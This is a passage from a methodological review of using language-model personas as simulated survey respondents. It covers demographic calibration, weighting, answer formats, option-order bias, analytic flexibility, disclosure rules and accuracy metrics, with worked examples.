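The combinations involving jobs were much worse. According to the documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each affect a person's job independently. Bae found that women made up 39.5% of managers in the collection, compared with 18.8% in the national statistics, and 29.3% of machine operators, compared with 9.7%. Only 40% of education graduates in the collection had professional jobs, compared with 83% in a survey of recent graduates, and limiting the comparison to personas aged 23 to 26 did not narrow the gap. Korea conscripts men, and Bae estimates that 26–29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active military duty, but only about 1% of men aged 19 to 25 in the collection were.

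The result for sex and occupation depends partly on how Bae sorted 2,120 job titles into official classes. It fails Bae's cutoff with one way of sorting and narrowly passes with another, although both show the same flattening of differences between men's and women's jobs. In NVIDIA's US collection, Bae's figures imply that women are about half of construction labourers, compared with 4% in official statistics. First names correctly followed year of birth in the Korean set, so the method can reproduce a link between traits when its designers build it in.

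### Details the model adds

When a census record lacks occupation, income or household, a language model often fills them in. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured how this affects results. They drew 1,000 people per US state from census tables that count people by the combination of age, sex, race and state. Six open models then added to these records at three levels of detail: standard categories such as income and occupation, then looser traits such as politics and hobbies, and finally a free-form life story.

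The more of each persona the models wrote, the further the simulated elections moved from the real ones. In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the plain census personas came closest to the real state results, and the most heavily embellished ones gave every state to the Democrats. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, although the real results were probably in the models' training text. Asking the models to be neutral made little difference. One model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead.

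The drift extended beyond politics. Personas with more invented detail preferred a more expensive green car to a cheaper ordinary one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the preferences show only that the added text changes the results. The tone of that text may explain the drift. It became more positive and more subjective with each stage, with many words such as "proud" and "community" and few mentions of hardship.

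Other audits found faults within individual personas. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models emphasized race and reduced minority lives to stereotypes in superficially positive descriptions. *Synthia* (2025), which builds personas from social media posts, found frequent contradictions in an earlier set of model-written backstories. *The Personality Trap* (2026) warns that unlikely combinations of traits can amplify a model's bias.

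*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) nevertheless argues for more detailed profiles. It also uses a model to add detail to census records, but it studies personality, where the drift in political opinion that Li and colleagues found may matter less.

Researchers can check invented details by tabulating job, income and household type within each age and sex group and comparing them with official tables. They can then run the same questions with and without those details. If the national result differs by more than it does between two identical runs, the details are influencing the answers and need their own supporting evidence.

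### Raking and post-stratification

When the mix is wrong and redrawing is impractical, weighting can repair part of it. Raking adjusts the weights to match one known total, then the next, and repeats until all of them fit. Suppose the population that was 70% under 50 is also half graduates, while the census figures are 55% and 40%:

| Cell | Personas | After matching age | After matching degrees | When both fit | Census |
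|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 40% | 31.4% | 27.1% | 27.6% | 25% |
| Under 50, no degree | 30% | 23.6% | 26.4% | 27.4% | 30% |
| 50 or over, degree | 10% | 15.0% | 12.9% | 12.4% | 15% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 20% | 30.0% | 33.6% | 32.6% | 30% |

Matching degrees pushes the under-50 share down to 53.5%, so the procedure adjusts age again, then degrees, until both totals settle. Each cell is still 2.6 points off the census, because raking multiplies whole rows and columns, which leaves the link between age and education unchanged. The odds of holding a degree are (40/30)/(10/20) = 2.67 times as high for younger personas as for older ones, both before and after raking, but the census ratio is 1.67. In the earlier example, where both totals already matched, raking would give every persona a weight of 1, so the errors in the cells would remain.

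Post-stratification uses the combined table instead. Each cell's weight is its census share divided by its persona share (the last column of the first table), so the weighted cells match the census exactly. This requires an official count and at least one persona for every cell. A weight of 3 also makes the result depend heavily on a few personas. Korean rules for election polls limit weighting ratios for sex, age group and region to between 0.7 and 1.5.

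Both methods act only on the traits in the table. Weighting by age and region does little to correct a wrong mix of occupations, and neither method changes any persona's answers.

### How close the Korean collection comes

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared NVIDIA's million Korean personas with real population data across 204 combinations of sex, age group and province. Their main reference was the resident register for April 2026, the month the personas were released, which lists 44 million people aged 19 and over. The total variation distance between the two was 1.81 points, equal to the margin of error of a random survey of about 2,900 people.

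For comparison, a million people drawn at random from the register would differ from it by about 0.5 points through chance. A population with the right total for each of the three traits but no link between them would differ by 5.2 points.

The distance changed a great deal with the official count Song and Hong chose:

| Reference | Distance, in points | After raking |
|---|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 | 0.73 |
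| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Resident register, October 2024 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Census of Korean nationals, 2024 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The collection matches the 2024 census of nationals as well as a random sample of about 30,000 people would. Its distance from the 2025 edition is 1.39 points. The collection is fixed, but Korea's population is ageing. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2% of the personas, the same as their share of registered adults in January 2025, but that share had risen to 16.3% by April 2026.

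The distance also depends on which population is used for comparison. The register counts nationals at their registered address, even if they live abroad, while the census counts people where they live. The 2024 census total includes 1.9 million foreign adults, and the distance from it is 1.42 points. An election pollster should use the register because Korean polls weight to it, but a company selling phones to everyone in Korea would want the census with foreigners included. A seller who quotes a single distance should therefore name the population and date used.

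Adjustment worked well on these three traits. Raking cut the distance from the April 2026 register to 0.73 points, with weights between 0.91 and 1.09. Post-stratification reduced it to zero by construction, with weights between 0.87 and 1.24. Post-stratification was possible because every cell held at least 246 personas. With single years of age, the table grows to 2,754 cells, 25 of them empty.

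### The right people with the wrong answers

Song and Hong call demographic alignment "necessary but not sufficient" for valid responses, and a second study of the same collection shows how large the remaining error can be. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had about 8,000 personas per model answer questions from the Korea Media Panel Survey, a national survey of 8,693 people interviewed at home in 2024. After they weighted the personas to match the survey's mix of sex and age, the average error on eight yes-or-no questions about using digital services was 17.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.8 for K-EXAONE, a Korean model. Sampling error in the survey accounts for less than one point per question.

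The errors were larger within groups, averaging 18.3 and 15.1 points across 14 sex-and-age groups. Assigning every group the national average would have produced an average error of only 11.6 points. Gemini's estimate of video streaming use among people in their sixties was 64 points too low.

The choice of reference survey also mattered here. Reported use of generative AI rose from 13.7% in the 2024 survey to 31.6% in the 2025 survey, and Gemini's overestimate shrank from 26 points to 7 when Kim and Cho compared the same answers with the 2025 data. But its underestimate of short-form video grew from 40 points to 58, and its average error barely changed.

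Kim and Cho needed real answers to correct the simulated ones. They used 30% of the survey's respondents (2,598 people) to estimate each model's error by age and sex, then subtracted it. In the remaining data, the average group error fell to 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.4 for K-EXAONE. Using the 2,598 people's answers directly, without a model, gave a lower error of 3.6 points.

The same study seems to contradict Li and colleagues on invented detail. When Kim and Cho reduced the personas to sex and age band, the group error rose to about 22 points for both models. However, the full personas also included province, occupation and education, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the life stories. The stories also described each person's media habits, which are directly relevant to questions about streaming and video.

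Simulated voters can match the census demographically and still vote differently from real voters. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, relied on this to study political bias in four models, building simulated voters from the census for six Korean elections.

A wrong mix still needs fixing first, because it can hide wrong answers. In the four-cell example above, the mix alone raised support from 50% to 54%. If the model had also underestimated support by 4 points in every cell, the total would have been 50%, and a comparison with the national survey would have shown no error.

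## Putting the questions to the model

Even when personas match the census, the question format can change the results more than the choice of model does. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) asked the same personas the same questions in two formats. When personas had to pick which of thirteen life events applied to them, the resulting percentages were wrong by 8.8 to 11.8 points on average, depending on the model. When they gave a probability for each event, the average error was 2.2 to 5.3 points, so the worst model using probabilities was more accurate than the best model picking events.

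Researchers mostly use four formats:

| Format | What the model returns | How it becomes a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Committed answer | One choice, or one set of choices, per persona | Count the choices |
| Probabilities | A probability for each option, per persona | Average over personas |
| Free text | A sentence or two per persona | Convert each text to a rating, then count |
| Direct estimate | Percentages for the whole population, with no personas | Average over a few repeats |

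They also have to decide how many questions to put in one prompt and in what order to list the options.

### One committed answer or a probability for each option

A single chosen answer per persona looks most like a real survey response, but less common answers tend to disappear from the results. Suppose 22% of adults have visited an emergency room and nothing in the personas shows which ones. "No" is the more likely answer for every persona, so if the model always gives the most likely answer, the result is 0%. If the model instead gives a 22% probability of "yes" for every persona, the average is correct.

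Doudkin found this pattern in "check all that apply" questions, using up to 500 personas with four traits each, such as gender, age band, region and education. The main results cover three questions. Two, on media use (5 options, answered by 3 models) and life events (13 options, 5 models), come from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US academic survey. The third, on the most important issues (16 options, at most two choices, 3 models), comes from the Eurobarometer in Germany. In 66 of the 128 combinations of a model and an option, no persona chose the option.

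Some of the options that no simulated respondent picked were common among real people. Two of the five models produced nobody who had visited an emergency room, though 22.1% of real respondents had. Nobody in two of the three German panels named immigration, but 23% of real Germans did. Changing the instruction that told personas to answer as was "typical and plausible" did not reduce the number of unpicked options. A buyer can run this check without human data by counting the options that no simulated respondent picks.

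The usual accuracy score hides much of the error on rare options. Doudkin used the mean absolute error, which, like Pew's average absolute error, is the average gap between the simulated and real percentages across the options. If the real figures are 40%, 22% and 4% and the panel gives 52%, 0% and 0%, the gaps are 12, 22 and 4 points and the score is 12.7. Missing the rarest option entirely added only 4 points to the sum of the gaps, so a panel can score respectably on a long list of rare options while giving many of them 0%.

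Probabilities left none of the 128 combinations empty, though any probability above zero fills a combination. But models rarely give a probability near zero, so they overstate how common rare experiences are. Across all six questions Doudkin ran, committed answers were 4.3 points more accurate on the rarest third of options, and probabilities were 17 points more accurate on the most common third.

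The German question exposed a second fault. Respondents could choose at most two issues, and the real percentages add up to 192. Two of the three models gave probabilities that added up to 620 and 760, which did worse than the same models' committed answers by 10 and 20 points. Scaling each persona's probabilities down to the permitted total made them do better than the committed answers. Doudkin devised this correction after seeing the problem, so it needs a new test.

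Probabilities can be accurate on average without showing what any one respondent would do. If two options each have a probability of 50%, the same half of the public might choose both, or one half might choose the first and the other half the second.

Some products return probabilities directly. Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe, gives a number for every option of a multiple-choice question. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, asked it how a randomly drawn member of Pew's panel had answered, and compared its probabilities with the real shares:

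| Question | Survey | Jev | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a retirement account | 56.4% | 69.7% | 13.3 |
| Has medical debt | 30.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 |
| Public education in 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% | 16.0 |
| Political division in 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 6.7 |
| Men and women similar as parents | 33.5% | 57.0% | 23.5 |
| Men and women similar at work | 63.3% | 61.3% | 1.9 |

The smallest and the largest error both came from questions about men and women, so accuracy on one question is a poor guide to accuracy on a similar one. Adding information about the respondent did not always help. Among men who said that "traditional values" described them well, Jev estimated that 16% see the sexes as similar at work, while the survey found 56%. For that question, predictions were better from sex alone than from sex and the real answer about traditional values. Wu and Xiao chose the questions themselves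 and tested one version of one model, so their figures show how large the errors can be but not how often they occur.

### Asking for the percentages with no personas

Doudkin also sent each model a single prompt asking what share of the population would choose each option. Across nine pairings of a model with a question, this direct estimate had a mean absolute error of 6.27 points when averaged over up to twenty repeats, and 6.45 with one repeat. The panels with committed answers had a mean absolute error of 12.39 points and were less accurate in every pairing. The Prolific study had also found the direct estimate more accurate than the panels.

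Panels with probabilities did slightly better than the direct estimate on average, at 5.34 points with the German probabilities scaled down, but they were better in only four of the nine pairings. A researcher who needs one national percentage gains little or nothing from simulating 500 people. But the direct estimate cannot show anything that depends on individuals, such as which options a person chooses together or how many.

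The result also weakens the common sales argument that a panel must be simulating people if it matches published percentages, because a model can produce those percentages without simulating anyone. All six questions came from public surveys, so the models may have learned the national results or something close to them. To get figures that nobody had published, Doudkin calculated the life-event percentages for three narrow demographic groups from the survey's raw data. For these groups, the direct estimate was off by 7.47 points and the better of the two panel formats by 7.65. Using the national percentages for every group, without a model, was off by 7.00 points.

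The finding comes from only three groups, but its direction deserves some trust because it goes against Doudkin's interest. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and declares a commercial interest in simulated panels.

### Free text converted to a rating

Market researchers often ask people how likely they are to buy a product, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of getting such a rating from a language model. The team came from PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The human data came from 57 US surveys, each about one proposed personal-care product, with 9,300 respondents in all.

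In the first method, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered with a single number. Nearly all their answers were 3, and almost none were 1 or 5, while real respondents mostly chose 4 or 5. In the second method, each model wrote a short free-text reply as the persona, and the same model turned that reply into a number in a new session.

The third method, semantic similarity rating, replaces the second model call with a calculation:

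1. The researchers write five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, from "very unlikely" to buy up to "very likely".
2. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, processes the reply and the five statements.
3. The program computes the similarity of the reply to each statement, subtracts the lowest of the five, and rescales the rest so that they total 1.

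If the similarities are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.61, subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.11. Dividing by their sum, 0.30, gives 0%, 7%, 17%, 40% and 37%. The persona counts partly as a 4 and partly as a 5, which suits a reply like "I'd probably buy it". Without the subtraction, the five shares would be almost equal, because all sentences about buying a product are similar. Maier and colleagues averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

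They used two scores. The first, distribution similarity, is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the real and simulated answers. If a quarter of people answer 3 or lower and every simulated answer is 3, the largest gap is 75 points, at 3, so the similarity is 0.25. The second, correlation attainment, measures whether the simulation puts the products in the right order.

| Method | Attainment, GPT-4o | Similarity, GPT-4o | Attainment, Gemini | Similarity, Gemini |
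|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 80% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Text, rated by the model | 85% | 0.72 | 90% | 0.59 |
| Text, semantic similarity | 90% | 0.88 | about 90% | 0.80 |

The 90% is the study's well-known "90% of human test–retest reliability", which is easy to misread because nobody took the surveys twice. Maier and colleagues split the respondents to each survey into two random halves and correlated the 57 product averages from one set of halves with those from the other. They then correlated the simulated averages with those from one set of human halves and divided this correlation by the first, averaging over 2,000 random splits.

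*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.724 between GPT-4o's averages and the human ones, so the simulated averages accounted for about half (0.724²) of the variation in the human averages. The 0.724 figure is 0.902 times the correlation between the two halves of the human sample, which was therefore roughly 0.80.

Like normalised accuracy, attainment can exceed 100%, because two noisy halves correlate less with each other than either does with the true averages. If the halves correlate at 0.80, a perfect list of true averages would correlate with one half at √0.80 = 0.89, giving an attainment of 0.89/0.80, or about 112%. The simulation therefore scored 90% out of a possible 112%.

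The score is not the share of people whose answers the model guessed correctly. It also doesn't measure sales, because the human data record only what people said they might buy. Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they say that performance on others is unknown. They had to write new statements to apply the method to another question from the same surveys, about how relevant each product was. On that question, attainment fell to 82%, while the simpler method, in which the model rated the text, reached 91%.

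In another experiment, Gemini answered the questions again without any demographic facts about the respondents. Similarity rose to 0.91, the best in the study, and the average rating matched the human one exactly, but attainment fell from 92% to 50% because the simulated customers did not distinguish well between good products and bad ones. The high similarity score would have misled a company choosing which toothpaste to launch.

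A second team studied only the conversion step in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026). Replacing formal reference statements with everyday language improved the accuracy of semantic similarity rating by 29 percentage points. Language models were more accurate still on 69 test replies, choosing the intended number 83% to 87% of the time, against 65% to 77% for the similarity method. But the models' ratings had only a quarter of the variance, whether a model rated its own text or another model's. Researchers studying how much people differ should therefore avoid using a model as the rater, or at least measure how much variance it removes.

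### One question at a time or the whole questionnaire

Most researchers send each question in a fresh session, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found that 66 of 75 preprints on simulated respondents used this "slow" approach, 17 used the "fast" one, which puts many questions into a single prompt, and eight of these used both.

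Lam and colleagues compared the two modes with GPT-5.4. They built personas from 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, and simulated each person 30 times in each mode. The results cover 8 questions on immigration and 19 on ethics.

| Measure | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the means, in human standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
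| Share of the human spread that remains | 24% | 23% |
| Match with human links between immigration answers (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Match with human links between ethics answers (correlation) | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Running time | 335 hours | 50 hours |
| Cost | $604 | $302 |

Fast sampling was as good or slightly better and cost half as much. Both modes failed in the same way. On 24 of the 27 questions they missed the human average in the same direction, and on eight questions every simulated answer was identical. For example, all the simulated Singaporeans agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living.

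The comparison is limited evidence about carry-over between questions, because Lam and colleagues still sent related questions together in slow mode. All eight immigration questions, for example, shared a prompt in both modes. They compared small blocks with a full questionnaire, so the effect of asking each question alone remains open. Fast mode saved $302 on 60,000 simulated people, so a tester can afford to run both modes on a small sample and see whether the answers differ.

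### The order of questions and options

A program can also build a simulated person by feeding each generated answer back to the model before asking the next question. The order of the questions should not matter, because the share of people with both a car loan and credit-card debt is the same whichever comes first. Suppose a model estimates that 50% of people have card debt and that 60% of those have a car loan, which makes 30% with both. If it also estimates that 40% have a car loan and that half of those have card debt, the share with both is 20%. The two results differ by 10 points, so at least one is wrong by 5 points or more, and the tester knows this without any human answers.

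Wu and Xiao ran this check on Jev with two groups of three questions. Reversing the order of the last two questions changed the simulated population by 8.8 points of total variation distance for the personal finance questions and 11.9 points for the race questions. In the finance group, with card debt first, Jev put 16% of people in both kinds of debt, compared with 28% in the survey. Agreement between the two orders would not have proved the model right, since a simpler calculation for the race questions gave the same result in either order and was still 23 points from the survey.

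The order of the answer options matters too. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put questions from the American Community Survey to dozens of models without personas. The models' choices depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and they tended to favour whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers moved closer to an even split.

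Shuffling the answer options removes the effect of position, but it cannot give the model an opinion it doesn't have. Suppose a model picks the first of four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, regardless of their content. In a fixed order, the first option appears to win a large majority. Averaged over all orders, each option gets 25%, the same as random guessing. Newer models may depend less on position. A tester can check this by asking each question with the options in their original order and then reversed. If the two results differ by more than two identical runs do, every persona should get the options in random order. A random order would make no sense for a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so half the personas can get the scale reversed instead.

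### Hundreds of defensible settings

Each of these choices is reasonable on its own, but a tester who tries many combinations will find some that make the simulation look better than it is. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much the results can vary with such choices. In the first of two studies, Cummins simulated 85 real people who had completed two psychological scales, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The simulations used 252 combinations of nine models, several levels of randomness or reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of grouping the questions.

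Among the real people, the two scales correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Changing only the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, was enough to alter the conclusion. With GPT-3.5 and everything else fixed, the correlation was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. No combination of settings was best overall. Settings that ranked people more accurately on the scales tended, if anything, to produce less accurate correlations between them.

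A sample of 85 people is small, so Cummins checked how much of this was noise in the human data. When he split the 85 at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations typically missed by 0.26. The typical setting was about as good as a second small human sample. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one of the 252 settings beat the human half, so a tester who picked a setting after seeing the results could nearly always report a success.

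Cummins's second study reanalysed the third study of Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 predicted one of a respondent's answers from the others. He compared how strongly the answers were linked to one another in the human and the simulated data. In the original study, the strengths of these links had a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of data. He then repeated the simulation for 500 of the respondents, using 66 combinations of model, temperature, prompt style and background information. In the 53 combinations that gave usable output, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Some models refused to guess age, gender and race. When these were left out, all 66 combinations were usable and the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

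The best result came from GPT-3.5 with a persona written as a short narrative, and the worst from Llama 3.3 with Argyle and colleagues' own interview format. The original finding therefore holds for the original settings and some others, but a researcher who had started with different, equally sensible settings could have published the opposite conclusion. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones.

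### Fixing the settings before the test

Picking the best of many settings produces a score that is too high even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose 66 settings are equally good, and chance typically moves each measured score by 0.05. The highest of the 66 will then sit about 0.12 above the true value. The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of data and measure their accuracy on another:

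1. Write down the purpose, the reference survey, the measure and the pass mark.
2. List every setting to try, including model, answer format, temperature, persona traits, wording and option order.
3. Divide the survey questions at random into two sets, keeping closely related questions together.
4. Try all the settings on the first set and choose one by the measure written down in step 1.
5. Run the chosen setting once on the second set and report that score as the result.
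6. Publish the scores of all the other settings as well, so that readers can see how much the choice mattered.

Registering the plan means depositing a dated copy with a public registry before the first run, so that outsiders can check that the plan was written first.

Cummins tried a version of this by splitting the respondents. In the first study, the best setting on one half came within 0.003 of the human correlation, but on the other half it gave −0.02 where the human correlation was 0.36. In the second study, with 500 people, the chosen setting scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. The sample therefore needs to be large enough that the best setting isn't chosen by luck. Splitting respondents also tests only whether a setting works for other people on the same questions. Most users want answers to new questions, so holding out questions is a closer test.

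A setting that works well on one subject has to be tested again on a new one. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full background information did best in Cummins's second study, but in the first it was less accurate than nearly three-quarters of the settings. Small differences between settings should be given little weight, because the average error moved by about a point when Doudkin collected the answers to one question a second time with the same model and prompts.

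### What to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US professional body for pollsters, changed its rules in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) bars members from using words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI, and requires them to disclose when a sample mixes real and simulated people. Researchers must also describe how they generated the responses, name the tasks AI performed and state at which steps people checked its output. They must publish the instructions given to chatbots, a rule that appears to cover prompts. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) also requires researchers to explain how AI-generated responses were produced.

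The code does not explicitly require the name and version of the model, but an AAPOR task force included them in the "enhanced" disclosures it drew up in May 2026. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, ask for the exact version, the dates of use, the route of access, the core prompts and whether the system kept a memory of earlier exchanges. They urge journals to make these items a condition of publication. A researcher who works through a vendor's platform and cannot find out these details should say so. The task force requires the number of human respondents but neither requires nor recommends a count of AI respondents. Such a count depends heavily on technical details, such as how often the program retried a request, and is a weak indicator of bias or data quality.

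A buyer should always ask for the enhanced items, because nobody can repeat a test without them. Bisbee found that the same prompt gave different results three months later, and a name like "GPT-4o" can refer to several successive versions. Lam and colleagues report their model's version date, temperature and prompt wording, which is enough for another team to attempt the same run. Doudkin did not record the exact version for every call, and so cannot say whether one of the models finished training before the survey results came out.

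## Comparing the answers with the survey

After fixing the settings and running the model, the tester can compare the simulated answers with the human ones. This is easiest one question at a time. It gets harder for subgroups, then for the links between people's traits and their answers, and finally for whole respondents.

### One question at a time

Suppose a survey asks how worried people are about some issue, and simulated respondents answer the same question:

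| Answer | People | Simulation | Gap | People, running total | Simulation, running total | Gap in running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very worried | 30% | 20% | −10 | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| 2. Fairly worried | 40% | 65% | +25 | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| 3. Not very worried | 20% | 14% | −6 | 90% | 99% | +9 |
| 4. Not at all worried | 10% | 1% | −9 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The average answer is 2.10 for people and 1.96 for the simulation, a small gap on a scale three points wide. But the averages don't show that one person in ten is not worried at all, while almost no simulated respondents gave that answer.

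Let pₖ be the share of people who choose option k, qₖ the simulated share, Pₖ and Qₖ the running totals, and K the number of options. Four measures are in common use:

mean absolute error = (1/K) Σ |pₖ − qₖ| = (10 + 25 + 6 + 9)/4 = 12.5 points

total variation distance = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ| = 50/2 = 25 points

Wasserstein distance = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ| = 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.34 scale points

ratio of standard deviations = 0.615/0.943 = 0.65

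The total variation distance is the easiest measure to interpret. Here it means that at least 25 of every 100 simulated respondents would have to change their answer for the two columns to match. The sum of the absolute differences is halved because each change narrows two gaps, one at the option the respondent leaves and one at the option they join.

The mean absolute error divides the sum of the same gaps by the number of options, so it shrinks as the list grows. If the questionnaire also offered "don't know" and nobody picked it, the mean absolute error would fall from 12.5 points to 10, although no answer had changed. The total variation distance would stay at 25. Mean absolute errors are therefore comparable only between questions with the same number of options.

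Neither measure accounts for how far the simulated answers are from the real ones. Suppose one simulation moves 25% of the public from "fairly worried" to "not very worried", and another moves 25% from "very worried" to "not at all worried". Both have a total variation distance of 25 points, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The Wasserstein distance suits ordered scales like this one, but it is meaningless for a question such as which party people vote for, because parties have no natural order.

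The standard deviation of the simulated answers is only about two thirds that of the human answers. This ratio doesn't measure where the answers lie on the scale, so one of the distances is also needed.

Santurkar and colleagues introduced Wasserstein scoring to this field in 2023, when they compared language models with the public on OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 Pew questions. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) point out in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that such comparisons compare totals rather than individual respondents.

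Sellers usually turn an error into a score by dividing it by the width of the scale, or simply by subtracting it from 100. The simulation in the example can then have any of these scores:

| Measure | Result | As a score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the averages | 0.14 scale points | 95 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.34 scale points | 89 |
| Mean absolute error | 12.5 points | 87.5 |
| Largest gap in the running totals (used by Maier and colleagues) | 15 points | 85 |
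| Total variation distance | 25 points | 75 |

A claim of "95% accuracy" means little unless the seller names the measure and gives a baseline. Random guessing would put 25% of respondents on each option, which gives a total variation distance of 20 points from the survey. The simulation does worse than guessing on this measure. It does slightly better on the Wasserstein distance, at 0.34 against 0.40 for guessing, because most of its misplaced answers are only one step from the right one.

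### How much of the gap is chance

A survey of 1,000 people would not match the public exactly either. The total variation distance between a random sample of n people and the population it comes from is, on average, about

0.4 × Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n).

For the question above, this is 2.1 points with 1,000 respondents. Two separate samples of 1,000 people would differ by about 2.9 points. The simulation differs from the survey by 25 points, far more than chance can explain.

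For a weighted survey, n should be the effective sample size. The margin of error in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) implies an effective sample size of about 3,750 for the 5,166 respondents to an August 2026 survey, so the typical chance distance on the example question is 1.1 points.

The formula gives only an average, and a tester also needs to know how large a distance chance could plausibly produce. Resampling the survey gives an answer:

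1. Draw as many respondents from the survey as it contains, at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Compute the distance between this new sample and the original survey.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and note the distance that only 5% of the samples exceed.
4. Compare the simulation's distance with that number.

If the survey has weights, each resampled person keeps their own. With a hundred questions, about five would exceed the threshold by chance even if the simulation were perfect, so a few small misses are not a concern.

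Some testers instead split the survey into two random halves and use the distance between them as the benchmark. This is easy, but it sets too lenient a standard for the simulation. Each half has only 500 of the 1,000 people, so the typical distance between the halves is 4.2 points, twice the typical distance between the full survey and the public. Testers who use this benchmark should halve it first.

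### Subgroups

Simulated answers that are accurate for a whole country are often less accurate for groups within it. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found this when they asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorised immigration. They call it a failure of structural consistency. The models also underrepresented minority opinions. The survey company Verasight reports the same pattern in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, with errors within four points for the whole population and about ten points on average for subgroups.

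Part of any subgroup error is noise in the human survey. On the question above, chance alone puts a group of 100 respondents about 6.6 points from the truth. Keeping the noise down to three points takes about 480 respondents in the group, which few surveys have for young graduates in one region, for instance. Over many groups, however, a tester can subtract the noise, because the average squared gap between simulated and surveyed shares is roughly

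(simulation's own error)² + p(1 − p)/n.

Suppose opinion is evenly split and the square root of the average squared gap is 7 points across many groups of 100 people. Sampling noise contributes 5² = 25 to the average squared gap of 49, so the simulation's own error is √(49 − 25) ≈ 4.9 points. Leaving the noise in would overstate that error by about 2 points.

The baseline for subgroups uses the whole survey's average answer as the prediction for every group. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to politics and technology. The groups differed by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for these groups were less accurate than the baseline. Kim and Cho's two models were also less accurate than this baseline on Korean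 data, so the result does not depend on one country or one type of question.

A model that is told about a group can do worse than a baseline that gives every group the national average. Suppose a group really lies d points from the national average, and the simulation gets the national figure right but puts the group s × d points away from it. The simulation's error for the group is |s − 1| × d and the baseline's is d, so the simulation is more accurate only if s is between 0 and 2. A model that gets the direction of every group difference right still does worse than the baseline if it makes the differences more than twice as large as they are. On one of the Eurobarometer scores, Grok's education gaps were 3.4 times the real ones, which would make its group errors 2.4 times the baseline's even if its national figure were perfect.

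Ratto found that the models widened the differences between groups on some topics and narrowed them on others, and seldom correctly identified which groups differed most. Models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different directions on the same question. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, group differences disappeared. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities, so an agency that used the simulated answers to plan services would make its largest mistakes about the people who depend on those services most.

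In Pew's September 2026 test, Smith reports, the simulated respondents erred towards exaggeration, even though they were digital twins, which are supposed to carry more information about a person than an ordinary persona. Smith and five colleagues, including Mercer, also tried timely and topical questions and examined how the twins expressed certainty and factual knowledge. They found that the results changed with the AI model.

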